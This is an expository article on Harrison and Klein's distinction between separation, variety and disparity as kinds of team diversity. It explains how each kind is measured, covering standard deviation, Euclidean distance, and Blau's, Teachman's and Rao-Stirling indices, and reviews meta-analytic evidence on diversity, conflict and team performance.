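# Separation, variety and disparity: three meanings of team diversity and how each is measured

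## What "a diverse team" can mean

Management researchers use "team diversity" to mean differences among team members in age, training, opinion, pay or any other characteristic. Many have studied whether such differences help or hurt teams. In *What's the Difference?*, Harrison and Klein (2007) argued that the term covers three distinct things, separation, variety and disparity, and that researchers who fail to distinguish them end up with muddled theories and unsuitable measurements. They introduced the distinction with three imaginary eight-member research teams, each studying how patients experience hospital treatment.

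Four of the eight members of Team S admire interpretive research, which relies on rich description, and the other four have no respect for it. Team V has one member from each of eight fields: a psychologist, a human factors engineer, a micro-economist, a sociologist, an anthropologist, a linguist, a hospital administrator and a practising physician. Team D has one renowned professor, the author of influential theories about how patients deal with health care professionals, and seven people who are new to behavioural research.

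Most observers would call all three teams diverse but expect different things of each. Team S will probably argue over how to run the study. Team V can draw on eight bodies of knowledge. In Team D, the novices may well keep their doubts to themselves when the professor speaks. Someone told only that a team was "highly diverse" could not predict which of these to expect.

Harrison and Klein define diversity as the distribution of differences among the members of a unit (a team, a department, a whole organisation) with respect to a common attribute. An attribute is a characteristic on which the researcher compares the members. In Team S it is attitude to interpretive research, in Team V discipline, and in Team D professional standing. A team is therefore diverse only with respect to a particular attribute. If all eight members of Team V held the same opinion of interpretive research, the team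 would be very diverse in discipline but have no diversity in attitude to interpretive research.

The definition also makes diversity a property of the team as a whole. How far one member differs from the others is a separate subject, known as relational demography. Some Japanese companies now speak of "intra-personal diversity", meaning the breadth of one person's knowledge and experience. In *ハリソン＝クライン「違いは何か？」*, a commentary on Harrison and Klein's paper, Taniguchi (2023) warns that this phrase will cause confusion if it catches on by itself, because the paper is about the diversity of a group.

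### The problem the typology addressed

By the time Harrison and Klein wrote, research on differences within teams had grown quickly. Their search of two literature databases found 19 studies of diversity for 1988, 45 for 1993, 66 for 1998 and 134 for 2003. The findings had not become clearer. Webber and Donahue's 2001 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) found no dependable effect on performance or cohesion, either for task-related differences such as length of service or for differences in gender and ethnicity. Research on pay was also inconsistent, with wide pay gaps linked to better performance in some studies and worse performance in others.

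Part of the trouble was that researchers drew on theories with opposite predictions. According to theories of similarity and attraction, people like and trust those who resemble them, so differences should cause conflict and drive members away. According to theories of information and decision-making, a group with more kinds of knowledge has more ideas and should solve hard problems better. In a third tradition, concerned with fairness and status, unequal rewards are thought to make members compete with one another and speak up less. The evidence for each tradition was mixed.

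Other scholars had responded by specifying how diversity acts and what strengthens or weakens its effect. Harrison and Klein welcomed this work but thought the problem began with the concept itself. Researchers rarely defined diversity, and when they did, they said only that differences existed. Hambrick and his colleagues, for example, had defined the heterogeneity of a top management team as "variation in team members' characteristics".

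A definition of that kind identifies the least diverse team, whose members do not differ on the attribute at all, but not the most diverse one. The most diverse team could be one whose members cover every position evenly, one split into two extreme camps, or one in which a single member stands far above the rest. It is therefore also unclear what would make a team more diverse. Researchers can rank teams by size or morale with some confidence, but they had no comparable way to rank them by diversity.

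### One minimum, three maxima

Separation is a difference in members' positions on an opinion, belief, value or attitude. It is greatest when half the team is at one extreme and half is at the other, as in Team S. Variety is a difference in kind, mainly in members' knowledge or experience. It is greatest when no two members share a category, as in Team V. Disparity is inequality in how much members have of something valued, such as pay, power or prestige. It is greatest when one member has all of it and the others have none, and Team D comes close to this.

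The three types coincide only at their minimum, where everyone has the same opinion, or the same background, or an equal share. A small example shows how they come apart above it. Suppose that eight people each receive a score from 0 to 7 on some attribute, and that the scores can fall in one of three patterns:

- Split: four people score 0 and four score 7.
- Spread: one person has each score from 0 to 7.
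- Top-heavy: seven people score 0 and one scores 7.

Which pattern is the most diverse depends on what the scores stand for. If they record agreement with a policy, the split team has the greatest possible separation, while all but one member of the top-heavy team hold the same view. If they are codes for eight professions, the spread team has the greatest possible variety, and the other two teams have only two professions each. If they are bonuses in thousands of dollars, the top-heavy team has the greatest possible disparity, because one person gets all the money.

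Many people picture the spread pattern when they hear the word "diverse". Harrison and Klein class an even spread of opinions along a scale as moderate separation. A team that moves from the split pattern to the spread pattern therefore becomes less diverse if the attribute is an opinion and more diverse if it is a profession. Researchers have to decide which type of diversity they mean before asking whether one team is more diverse than another.

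The table lists the three types of diversity with their usual attributes, the indices researchers use to measure them, and the effects theorists usually predict.

| Type | Typical attributes | Team at maximum | Indices | Usual predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | Opinions, beliefs, values and attitudes, especially about the team's goals and methods | Two equal camps at opposite ends of the line | Standard deviation; mean Euclidean distance | Weaker cohesion, more conflict, less trust, poorer performance |
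| Variety | Expertise, functional background, industry experience, network ties | Every member in a different category | Blau's index; Teachman's index | More creativity and innovation, better decisions, more flexibility, more disagreement about the task |
| Disparity | Pay, income, prestige, status, decision-making authority | One member holds everything | Coefficient of variation; Gini coefficient | Less input from members, more internal competition, more departures |

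An attribute such as gender, age or length of service can count as separation, variety or disparity, depending on how the researcher interprets the difference.

People also use "diversity" in ways that the three types don't cover. Modi, Lungeanu and colleagues (2025), in *The differential impacts of team diversity as variability versus atypicality*, distinguish highly variable teams, whose members bring a wide range of attributes, from highly atypical teams, whose members bring attributes that are rare in the surrounding organisation or field. A team of eight linguists on a hospital study would be atypical, but in Harrison and Klein's terms it would have no variety of discipline.

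### What kind of number the attribute is

The indices in the table are not interchangeable, partly because they require different kinds of data. The standard account of those kinds is S. S. Stevens's *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Stevens described measurement as assigning numerals to objects or events according to rules, and sorted scales by how much one can change the numerals without losing information.

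On a categorical scale, which Stevens called nominal, numbers serve only as labels. His example is the numbering of football players, who could swap numbers and be identified just as well. Discipline is also categorical. A researcher may code psychologists as 1 and linguists as 2, but the size and order of these codes have no meaning, so the researcher can only count how many members fall into each category.

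On an interval scale, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero point is a convention. Temperature is the usual example. Readings of 10, 20 and 40 degrees Centigrade correspond to 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The gap between the upper two readings is twice the gap between the lower two on either scale (20 against 10, and 36 against 18). Ratios change in the conversion, since 20 is twice 10 but 68 is not twice 50. Stevens allowed the standard deviation on interval scales because it depends on distances from the average.

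A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. Length, weight and simple counts are ratio scales, and so is pay, since zero means no pay in any currency. Stevens allowed the coefficient of variation only for ratio scales, because it divides by the average, which makes sense only if zero means none.

Any index that divides by a team's average depends on how the researcher numbers the response options. Suppose eight team members rate their agreement with a policy from 1 to 7, and four choose 1 and four choose 7. The average is 4. If the same seven options are numbered 0 to 6, the average is 3, and if they are numbered −3 to +3, it is 0. The members' opinions are the same each time, but the index has different values under the first two numberings and is undefined under the third, because it would divide by zero.

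On an opinion questionnaire, the step from "neutral" to "agree" may not be as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". If only the order of the answers is certain, the scale is ordinal, like the hardness scale for minerals. Stevens thought that most of the scales psychologists commonly used were ordinal. Strictly speaking, researchers should not compute averages or standard deviations from such scales. Stevens accepted the practice because it often leads to fruitful results, but he advised caution about the conclusions.

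Statisticians have disputed Stevens's whole scheme. Almost fifty years later, Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who apply his categories ignore both the early criticisms and more recent developments in data analysis. But the argument from the relabelled questionnaire holds however that dispute is resolved, because if printing new labels on the answer sheet changes an index, that change cannot reflect anything about the team.

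### Reading a correlation as an effect size

Studies of diversity mostly report their results as correlations. Researchers score each team on a diversity index and on an outcome such as performance. The correlation coefficient, r, ranges from −1 to +1 and measures how well one score predicts the other across all the teams. A positive r means that more diverse teams tended to perform better, and a negative r means that they tended to perform worse, but neither is enough to show that diversity was the cause.

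The size of r is harder to interpret than its sign. In the best-known guide, the statistician Jacob Cohen labelled .10 small, .30 medium and .50 large. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, report that Cohen later told friends he regretted suggesting these labels, and they regard the labels as meaningless without a point of comparison. As familiar examples, they give correlations of about .11 between taking an antihistamine and relief from a runny nose, about .14 between taking a pain reliever such as ibuprofen and feeling less pain, .26 between being male and weighing more, and .44 between height and weight among American adults. They conclude that an r of .05 is very small, .10 small, .20 medium and .30 large, and that values of .40 or more in psychological research are likely to be gross overestimates.

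A correlation can also be expressed as a difference in success rates. In the method Rosenthal and Rubin devised in 1982, the percentage of more diverse teams that succeed is 50 plus half of 100 × r. If half of 200 teams are more diverse and half are less diverse, and 100 of the 200 succeed, an r of .10 means that 55 of the more diverse teams succeed, against 45 of the less diverse ones. With an r of .30, the figures are 65 and 35. The method assumes these even splits, so the figures illustrate the strength of the link and are not a forecast for real teams.

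Many researchers report r squared, the "percentage of variance explained", instead of r, so a correlation of .30 becomes only 9 per cent. Funder and Ozer consider this misleading and borrow an example in which a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever coins land heads. The nickel's result correlates with the total payoff at .447 and the dime's at .894, which is twice as high, just as the dime is worth twice as much. Squaring the correlations gives 20 and 80 per cent, which wrongly suggests that the dime matters four times as much.

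An effect size can also be judged against those typical of its field. In 2015 Bosco, Aguinis and colleagues, in *Correlational Effect Size Benchmarks*, gathered 147,328 correlations from 1,660 articles in two journals of applied psychology, a field close to research on teams. When they divided the correlations into thirds by size, the boundaries were roughly a half to a third of the values Cohen had proposed. For links between attitudes and behaviour, the medium range was .10 to .24. *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* argues against this approach because a field's typical result takes no account of the setting, participants and methods of the study in hand. That objection seems right, within limits, and Bosco's figures are best used to check whether a result is unusual, since they cannot show whether it matters.

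The findings that troubled Harrison and Klein still look weak. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024), in *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance*, pooled 615 reports and found average correlations below .10, which they describe as insubstantial. Averages this small could mean that diversity makes little difference to any team, or that it has real effects in opposite directions that cancel out. If separation correlated with performance at −.20 and variety at +.20, an analysis that combined them equally as "diversity" would produce an average of zero.

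## Separation, or members at opposing positions

To test whether separation harms teams, researchers need to measure how far apart members' positions are. The standard deviation (SD) and the mean Euclidean distance both measure this using members' scores on a scale, such as their agreement with a policy from 1 to 7.

### Two measures of distance

The SD compares each member with the team's average. If n is the number of members, xᵢ the score of member i and m the average score, then

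SD = √[ Σᵢ (xᵢ − m)² ÷ n ]

where Σᵢ means adding up over all members. Suppose that four of a team's eight members choose 1 and the other four choose 7. The average is 4, and everyone is 3 points away from it. Each squared distance is 9, so the average of the squares is also 9, and the SD is its square root, 3.

The mean Euclidean distance compares the members with one another. Each member i first gets a distance of their own from the whole team,

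dᵢ = √[ Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)² ÷ n ]

and the index is the average of these distances over all members. In the same team, someone who chose 1 is 0 points from the four people who chose 1 (the sum includes the member in question) and 6 points from the four who chose 7. The squares add up to 4 × 36 = 144. Dividing by 8 gives 18, and the square root of 18 is 4.24. Every member of this team has the same distance, so 4.24 is also the value for the team.

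On a 1 to 7 scale, no team can score higher than one split evenly between 1 and 7. For the SD, the proof uses the fact that the mean squared distance from a team's average is never larger than the mean squared distance from any other point. The squared SD therefore cannot exceed the mean squared distance from 4, the midpoint of the scale. Nobody can be more than 3 points from the midpoint, so the squared SD is at most 9 and the SD at most 3. The SD reaches 3 only when half the team is at each end, because every member must be at an end and the average must be exactly 4. A team of seven cannot divide in half, so its maximum is slightly lower, at 2.97.

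The limit for the mean Euclidean distance follows from the limit for the SD. Multiplying out the squares gives dᵢ² as the squared SD plus the square of the member's own distance from the average, so the team average of dᵢ² is twice the squared SD. The average of several numbers is never larger than the root of the average of their squares, so the mean Euclidean distance is at most √2 times the SD. Since the SD is at most 3, the limit is √2 × 3 ≈ 4.24. The mean Euclidean distance equals √2 times the SD only if all members have the same dᵢ, as they do in an even split. On a scale running from l to u, the maximum is (u − l) ÷ 2 for the SD and (u − l) ÷ √2 for the mean Euclidean distance.

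Harrison and Klein's paper also contains a figure of 5.61, which does not fit a four-four split. It is √(7 × 36 ÷ 8), the Euclidean distance of one member at one end of the scale when the other seven are at the other end. But the mean distance for that team is only 2.56, below the 4.24 of the even split, because each of the seven has a distance of 2.12.

### What the indices leave out

Very different teams can have nearly the same SD. The table gives both indices for four teams of eight.

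| Team | Scores | SD | Mean Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camps at opposite ends | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| Moderate camps | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Even spread | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.87 | 2.57 |
| Lone dissenter | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 1.98 | 2.56 |

The last three teams have SDs between 1.87 and 2.00, but one has two opposing camps with nobody in the middle, one is evenly spread, and one is unanimous except for a single member. The mean Euclidean distance distinguishes the moderate camps from the even spread a little better, but it is almost the same for the even spread and the lone dissenter. A researcher who claims that teams were split into camps therefore has to show how the scores were distributed, for instance by counting how many members gave each answer.

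Numbering the same answers from 0 instead of 1 changes neither index, since neither divides by the average, but both depend on how many answers the scale offers. An even split between the ends gives an SD of 2 and a distance of 2.83 on a 1 to 5 scale, and an SD of 50 and a distance of 70.7 on a 0 to 100 scale. An SD of 2 is the most a team can have on a five-point scale, but on a seven-point scale it may come from a split between two moderate positions.

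Researchers can divide each index by its maximum so that it runs from 0 to 1. This makes results from two questionnaires comparable only if the end points of their scales mean the same thing, which is doubtful when one scale ends in "agree" and the other in "agree completely".

### Why distance should cause trouble

The best-known reason to expect harm from separation is similarity attraction, the tendency to like people who share one's attitudes. Agreement reassures people that their own views are sound and makes others' behaviour easier to predict. A meticulous member may be irritated by a less careful one, and a member who values teamwork may struggle to work with one who prefers to be left alone. Members who dislike each other talk less and help each other less, which makes the team's work worse.

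Social categorization theory gives a different reason for a similar prediction. People sort themselves and others into groups, then trust and favour their own. In a team divided into two camps, the groups are obvious, and members may start to judge a proposal by who made it. A third account, attraction-selection-attrition, holds that organisations attract and choose people who resemble their existing members, and that people who fit badly leave, so members become more alike over time.

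All three accounts support the usual prediction that separation leads to weaker cohesion, more conflict and poorer performance. If the third account is right, though, the most divided teams may break up before anyone studies them, leaving researchers to compare teams with little separation and teams with a moderate amount. The correlations they find would then understate the effect of a four-four split.

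### Symmetry and the team's average

The prediction assumes that separation is symmetrical, meaning that a given distance between members has the same effect anywhere on the scale. If the attribute is liking for teamwork, scored from 1 to 7, a team whose members all score 2 and a team whose members all score 6 both have an SD of 0, so they should be equally cohesive. A team with half its members at 1 and half at 3 should have the same problems as one with half at 5 and half at 7, since both have an SD of 1. This is implausible for liking for teamwork, because people who all dislike it are unlikely to form a close team even though they agree with one another.

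For this reason researchers need to control for the team's average. They fit a regression, an equation that predicts cohesion from the average and the SD together. The coefficient on the SD then estimates how cohesion differs between teams that have the same average but different separation.

The average also limits how large the SD can be. On a 1 to 7 scale, a team with average m can have an SD of at most √[(m − 1) × (7 − m)]. The limit is 3 at an average of 4 but only 1.98 at an average of 6.25, which is the SD of a team with seven members at 7 and one at 1. In a sample where most teams score near the top, the teams with large SDs are therefore mostly those with lower averages. A researcher who leaves the average out of the analysis could attribute to separation an effect that low enthusiasm caused.

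Controlling for the average still assumes that separation has the same effect at every level. To test that assumption, researchers add the product of the two:

cohesion = a + b × average + c × SD + e × (average × SD)

If e is zero, the effect of separation is symmetrical. Otherwise, the effect of the SD is c + e × average, so it varies with the team's average. Suppose the average is expressed as points above or below the typical team, c is −0.30 and e is +0.15. One more point of SD then lowers cohesion by 0.30 in a typical team, by 0.60 in a team two points below it, and not at all in a team two points above it, so reporting only the −0.30 would misstate the effect in the other two teams.

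*To Your Heart's Content* (Barsade, Ward and colleagues, 2000), for example, studied 62 American top management teams and measured positive affect, the disposition to be cheerful and energetic. Managers whose disposition matched that of their team viewed relations within the group more positively and believed they had more influence. In teams that were more diverse in positive affect, chief executives used participatory decision making less, and the companies had weaker financial results. A working-paper version described the link with participatory decision making as only marginally significant.

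In exploratory analyses of 62 teams, Barsade and colleagues found the most conflict and the least cooperation in teams that were diverse in positive affect and also low in it on average. Diversity in positive affect seems to have been more harmful in these teams than in teams with a high average, whereas symmetry implies that the same spread has the same effect at either level. Later studies need to test this result, but it shows that a researcher who looks only at the SD can miss differences that depend on the average.

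### Differences in personality, values and culture

*The Relationship Between Team Deep-Level Diversity and Team Performance* (Triana and colleagues, 2021) is the largest test of these predictions. It pooled 280 effect sizes from 94 papers on "deep-level" diversity, meaning differences in personality, values or culture that are not visible at first sight. It reports correlations corrected for measurement error, which are somewhat larger than the raw ones. The correlation with team conflict, for example, rose from .12 to .14 after correction.

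Deep-level diversity had almost no correlation with performance (−.01 across 93 correlations). Its correlations with how team members felt and worked together were small but in the predicted direction. The table shows these correlations for all deep-level differences together and then for each kind. "Shared states" include cohesion, trust and identification with the team, and "positive processes" include communication, cooperation and information sharing.

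| Differences in | Shared states | Positive processes | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | −.09 | −.13 | .14 |
| Personality | −.07 | .03 | .06 |
| Values | −.12 | −.33 | .19 |
| Culture | −.03 | .03 | .29 |

Values come closest to what Harrison and Klein mean by separation, and they show the predicted pattern most clearly. The correlation of −.33 between value differences and positive processes is large for this field, but results varied widely between studies. Triana and colleagues estimate that the true correlation lies between −.70 and .05 in 90 per cent of settings. Personality differences had little relation to any of the outcomes. The estimate of .29 for cultural differences and conflict is based on only five correlations, from 365 teams.

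Deep-level differences go with more conflict and poorer cooperation yet leave performance almost unchanged, largely because each indirect effect is the product of two modest correlations. Deep-level diversity correlated at .14 with conflict, and conflict at −.20 with performance. Multiplying the two gives −.03, the indirect effect Triana and colleagues report for that path. They report indirect effects of −.05 through positive processes and −.03 through shared states. They estimated each path separately, so the three effects should not be added together. Each is detectable with thousands of teams, but a manager would not notice effects of that size in any one team.

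The correlations also vary by type of team. Triana and colleagues expected executives to cope better with deep-level differences, but found the opposite. Deep-level differences correlated at −.37 with positive processes in executive teams and −.03 in other teams. For shared states, the correlations were −.26 and −.07. Teams with complex tasks had poorer processes when their members differed (−.18), while teams with simple tasks did not (−.01).

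These figures have two weaknesses as evidence about separation. The original studies measured deep-level diversity in many ways, which included the SD and Euclidean distance but also Blau's index, a measure of variety, and the coefficient of variation, a measure of disparity. Some of the pooled correlations therefore measure something other than separation, and the mixture could hide a stronger effect. The order of events is also uncertain. Thirty of the 94 reports measured some variables later than others, but none measured diversity, team processes and performance at three separate times. Teams that do badly may start to quarrel, and members who quarrel may come to see their values as further apart. This could affect the results of the studies that relied on members' own perceptions of how much they differed.

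### From conflict to performance

The prediction that separation harms performance depends on a second link, from conflict to performance, for which there is much more evidence. *The paradox of team conflict revisited* (Yuan, Yin and Sun, 2026; first published online in 2025) pooled 268 samples of teams from 251 articles and distinguished four kinds of conflict. Task conflict is disagreement about the content and goals of the work, and relationship conflict is personal friction. Process conflict concerns how to carry out the work, such as who should do what, and status conflict concerns members' rank within the team.

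All four types of conflict correlated negatively with performance: −.09 for task conflict, −.28 for relationship conflict, −.33 for process conflict and −.38 for status conflict. The figure for status conflict is the least secure because it comes from only 15 samples, and status conflict has more to do with disparity than with separation. These correlations are corrected for measurement error. With a different correction, described in the article's *Online Appendix*, they shrink to −.07, −.23, −.26 and −.32, in the same order.

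The estimate for task conflict was −.23 in De Dreu and Weingart (2003), based on 25 studies, and −.01 in *The paradox of intragroup conflict* (de Wit, Greer and Jehn, 2012), based on 95. Yuan and colleagues had 211 samples and used methods close to those of de Wit and colleagues, so they attribute the change to the larger body of evidence.

For task conflict, the spread around the average correlation is more informative than the average. Yuan and colleagues estimate that in 80 per cent of situations the true correlation between task conflict and performance lies between −.48 and .30. If these true correlations follow a bell curve, task conflict would go with better performance in about 38 per cent of situations and with worse performance in the rest. The same calculation gives about 14 per cent for relationship conflict.

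Multiplying Triana's .14 by the −.28 for relationship conflict gives −.04 as an estimate of how much harm separation does by causing conflict. By Rosenthal and Rubin's method, 48% of more separated teams would succeed, compared with 52% of less separated ones. If the conflict is purely about the task, the product is −.01 and the gap almost disappears. The estimate is crude because Triana's .14 pools several kinds of conflict, but separation would need a much stronger tie to relationship conflict to do substantial damage this way.

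Even these figures may overstate the harm. The correlation between task conflict and performance was more negative when team members rated their own performance than when someone else did, and when researchers measured both at the same time. Either result could arise because members of an unhappy team rate everything low. But in samples where researchers measured relationship conflict more than once, its negative correlation with performance grew stronger at later measurements, while the correlation for task conflict did not change.

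### The case for useful disagreement

Some researchers argue that teams need a certain amount of disagreement. Group members tend to discuss what they all already know and leave out facts that only one of them knows. When two people disagree about what to do, each has to give reasons, which may include facts that nobody else had heard. A team that agrees from the start has little reason to look for such facts. Early theorists therefore thought task conflict might protect teams from groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to settle on a view without examining it.

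Experiments on group decisions support this mechanism. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, asked 135 groups of three to choose between four job candidates. They divided the information so that members could identify the best candidate only by pooling what they knew. When all three members favoured the same wrong candidate before the discussion, the group almost never chose the right one. Groups whose members disagreed chose the right one significantly more often, even if no member had initially favoured that candidate. These groups also discussed the candidates more intensively.

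Whether the disagreement is sincere also seems to matter. Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate to argue against whatever the group prefers. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared appointed advocates with people who actually held the minority view, and found that the sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking in the rest of the group. A likely reason is that people feel less need to reconsider when they know the objector is playing a role.

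These experiments used short-lived groups with one problem to solve and no history of bad feeling. In workplace teams, disagreements about the task often turn personal or accompany existing quarrels. Average correlations among the four kinds of conflict in the *Online Appendix* range from .49 to .79. Task conflict was more harmful where it was closely correlated with relationship conflict. When this was the only moderator in the analysis, a rise of .5 in the correlation between the two, say from .2 to .7, lowered the correlation between task conflict and performance by about .20. With the other moderators included, the drop was about .12. De Wit and colleagues had found the same pattern in 2012 and also concluded that task conflict does less harm when members keep it apart from personal friction.

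De Wit and colleagues also reported more favourable results for top management teams and for studies that measured decision quality or financial performance. More recently, however, Yuan and colleagues found no difference between top management teams and others. They found that task conflict harmed overall effectiveness most and other aspects of performance, such as decision quality, less, but it had no significant positive correlation with any of them. Task conflict did more harm in larger teams and in teams doing routine production or service work, perhaps because there is less to discover by arguing about routine work.

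The wording of the questions may also affect the results. The most widely used questionnaire has questions about "conflict" and "disagreement" in general, while a newer one by Behfar and colleagues has questions about debates and discussions. In studies using the newer one, task and relationship conflict overlapped less. Correlations with performance were also more favourable, by .29 in the main analysis, but this difference fell to about .11 and was no longer statistically significant when Yuan and colleagues changed or dropped the correction for measurement error. It is therefore too early to conclude that open debate helps teams where "conflict" does not.

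A little disagreement is not necessarily safer than a lot. When Yuan and colleagues compared whole samples, the correlation between task conflict and performance was consistently negative where average conflict was low, and began to rise only once that average passed 2.30 on a five-point scale. They checked whether smaller SDs near the end of the scale explained this result and found that they did not. Their explanation is that teams used to arguing have learned how to do it, whereas a team used to harmony may take any disagreement as a threat. But because the comparison is between samples, it does not show that a particular team would improve if its members argued more.

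DeChurch and colleagues (2013) pooled 45 independent studies with 3,218 teams and separated the amount of conflict in a team from the way members handled it. After they accounted for the amount of task and relationship conflict, the way members handled it explained a further 13 per cent of the variance in performance, equivalent to a correlation of about .36. That correlation is far stronger than the −.09 for task conflict, although teams that are doing well may also find it easier to argue politely. Some ways of handling conflict helped performance and others harmed it.

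The hiring groups' members disagreed because they had seen different information, and they could settle the disagreement by sharing it. Two people with opposed values may have no such facts to exchange. They may even tell each other less, since differences in values correlate at −.33 with positive processes, which include information sharing. Someone who wants a team to uncover what its members know would therefore do better to choose people with different information than people with opposed values.

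## Variety, or members who know different kinds of things

A team has variety when its members have different information. The two usual measures, Blau's index and Teachman's index, both start from the number of members in each category, such as a discipline or a job function.

### Two measures of spread across categories

If pₖ is the share of the team in category k, then

Blau's index = 1 − Σₖ pₖ²

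where Σₖ means adding up over all categories. Team V, the hospital research team with one member from each of eight disciplines, has a share of 1/8 in every category. Each share squared is 1/64, the eight squares add up to .125, and the index is .875. A team of eight psychologists has a single share of 1, so its index is 0.

Blau's index is also the probability that two members picked at random differ in discipline, with the first returned to the team before the second pick. The chance that both picks fall in category k is pₖ × pₖ, so the sum of squares is the chance that they share a category, and the index is 1 minus that sum. In Team V, whose eight members all have different specialties, the picks match only when the same person is picked twice, which happens one time in eight. The team therefore scores below 1, an effect that corrections for small teams remove. The formula is also called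 the Gini-Simpson index, as in Leydesdorff (2018), *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity*.

The highest possible value depends on the number of categories, K. Some algebra turns the formula into

Blau's index = (K − 1) ÷ K − Σₖ (pₖ − 1/K)²

The last term is zero only if every category has the same share, so the maximum is (K − 1) ÷ K, which is .5 for two categories, .75 for four and .875 for eight. A score of .5 therefore means an even mix of men and women, but a rather uneven mix of eight disciplines.

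To compare attributes with different numbers of categories, researchers divide Blau's index by its maximum. The result is the index of qualitative variation (IQV):

IQV = Blau's index × K ÷ (K − 1)

The normalized Blau index, which is Blau's index multiplied by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of possible categories, runs from 0 to 1. With K set to eight, Team V scores .875 × 8/7 = 1. The researcher still has to decide what K is. If K is twenty because the personnel form lists twenty disciplines, Team V scores only .875 × 20/19 = .92, although no team of eight could score higher.

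Teachman's index uses logarithms instead of squares:

Teachman's index = −Σₖ pₖ × ln pₖ

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and empty categories contribute zero. The formula gives the entropy of the category shares, which measures how uncertain one would be about the discipline of a member picked at random. A team of eight psychologists has an index of 0 because there is no uncertainty. Team V has an index of ln 8, or 2.08. With base-2 logarithms, its index would be exactly 3, because three yes-or-no questions, each ruling out half of the remaining disciplines, are enough to identify one of eight. The maximum is ln K, so it grows as researchers add categories.

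A value such as 2.08 is hard to interpret by itself, but both indices can be converted into a number of equally filled categories. For Blau's index, this number is 1 ÷ (1 − index), and for Teachman's it is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the index. Both give 8 for Team V. They differ when the shares are unequal, because Blau's index squares the shares, which gives most weight to the largest categories, while Teachman's uses their logarithms, which gives more weight to small ones. For example, Blau's index is higher for a team of four psychologists and four physicians than for a team of six psychologists, one physician and one linguist (.50 against .41), but Teachman's is higher for the second team (.74 against .69). A researcher who cares whether a field is represented at all has some reason to prefer Teachman's.

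### Who draws the categories

Five members of Team V are social or behavioural scientists: the psychologist, the micro-economist, the sociologist, the anthropologist and the linguist. A researcher who uses broader categories might count them as one group, with the engineer, the administrator and the physician each in a separate group. The shares are then 5/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 1/8, and Blau's index is 1 − 28/64 = .5625. Teachman's index falls from 2.08 to 1.07, although the team's members and what they know have not changed.

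Merging two categories with shares a and b lowers Blau's index by 2ab, because (a + b)² is larger than a² + b² by that amount. The five social scientists form ten pairs, and putting them all in one category lowers the index by 2 × 1/64 for each pair, a total of 20/64, or .3125. Broader categories therefore never raise a team's score, and they leave it unchanged only if no more than one of the merged categories has members.

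Broad categories lower some teams' scores more than others, so the choice of categories can change which team scores higher. Eight social scientists from eight different disciplines score .875 with narrow categories and 0 with broad ones. Four psychologists and four physicians score .50 either way.

The formula doesn't determine whether two fields should count as one category or two, so the researcher has to justify that choice by the task. In a study of how patients describe pain, a psychologist and a linguist would probably notice different things, and merging their fields would hide that difference. If the task is to plan a hospital's ventilation, both know about equally little, so merging them loses little. The categories are also only a proxy for knowledge. Two psychologists may have less in common than a psychologist and a sociologist who trained in the same survey methods, but an index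 based on degrees treats the two psychologists as identical.

### Adding distances between disciplines

Blau's and Teachman's indices treat every pair of categories as equally far apart. Replacing Team V's physician with a second kind of economist would leave both indices unchanged, provided that the researcher gave the newcomer a separate category. Stirling (2007), in *A general framework for analysing diversity in science, technology and society*, proposed a broader approach, and the best-known index of this kind multiplies each pair of shares by a distance:

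Rao-Stirling diversity = Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × dᵢⱼ, over all pairs of different categories i and j

where each pair counts twice, once in each order, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between the categories. If every distance is 1, the result is Blau's index. If the five social sciences are 0.2 apart and all other pairs are 1 apart, Team V scores .625. With a distance of 0 between the social sciences, it scores .5625, the same as when they form one category. Merging disciplines thus amounts to claiming that they don't differ at all, and keeping them separate amounts to claiming that they differ as much as any two fields can.

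Stirling calls this distance "disparity", but in Harrison and Klein's typology disparity means inequality in something valued, such as pay. They also define "variety" differently. Stirling uses it only for the number of categories present, and uses "balance" for how evenly the members fill them. Harrison and Klein's variety covers both. Research on science uses Stirling's vocabulary widely. For example, *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?* separates variety, balance and disparity among the disciplines that a piece of research draws on.

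An index that uses distances between categories depends on how their similarity is inferred. There are many ways to do this, and *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* objects that the choice among them is ad hoc. Specialists also disagree about what the product of shares measures. Ronald Rousseau holds that it captures both variety and balance, while Leydesdorff thinks that one factor cannot stand for two concepts and proposes measuring each separately. His index multiplies the fraction of possible categories present by the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, and by the average distance. Boston's and Rotterdam's patents both score .80 on Rao-Stirling diversity, but on Leydesdorff's index Boston's score .49 and Rotterdam's score .15.

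However, his formula would give Team V a diversity of 0, even though the team has one member in each discipline, because the Gini coefficient is 0 when all shares are equal. For teams, it is probably simpler to compute Blau's index with both narrow and broad categories and see whether the conclusions change.

### Why different knowledge should help

One argument for variety comes from cybernetics, the study of control systems. According to the law of requisite variety, which W. Ross Ashby formulated in 1956, a system can control its surroundings only if it has enough different responses for the different disturbances it meets. A thermostat that can only switch on the heating cannot cool a room on a hot day. By analogy, a team that faces many kinds of problem needs members who can respond in many ways. The same reasoning implies that a team whose problems are all of one kind gains nothing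 from further variety.

Theories of information processing start from the facts and methods a team has available. People with different training notice different things and know different people outside the team. *Workplace Diversity and Innovation Performance* (Østergaard and Timmermans, 2023), a review of 42 articles, describes innovation as mostly the recombination of existing knowledge. Organisations tend to look for ideas close to what they already know, which is efficient but may not turn up what a new problem needs. Employees with unfamiliar backgrounds widen the search, partly because they can use knowledge from outside the firm.

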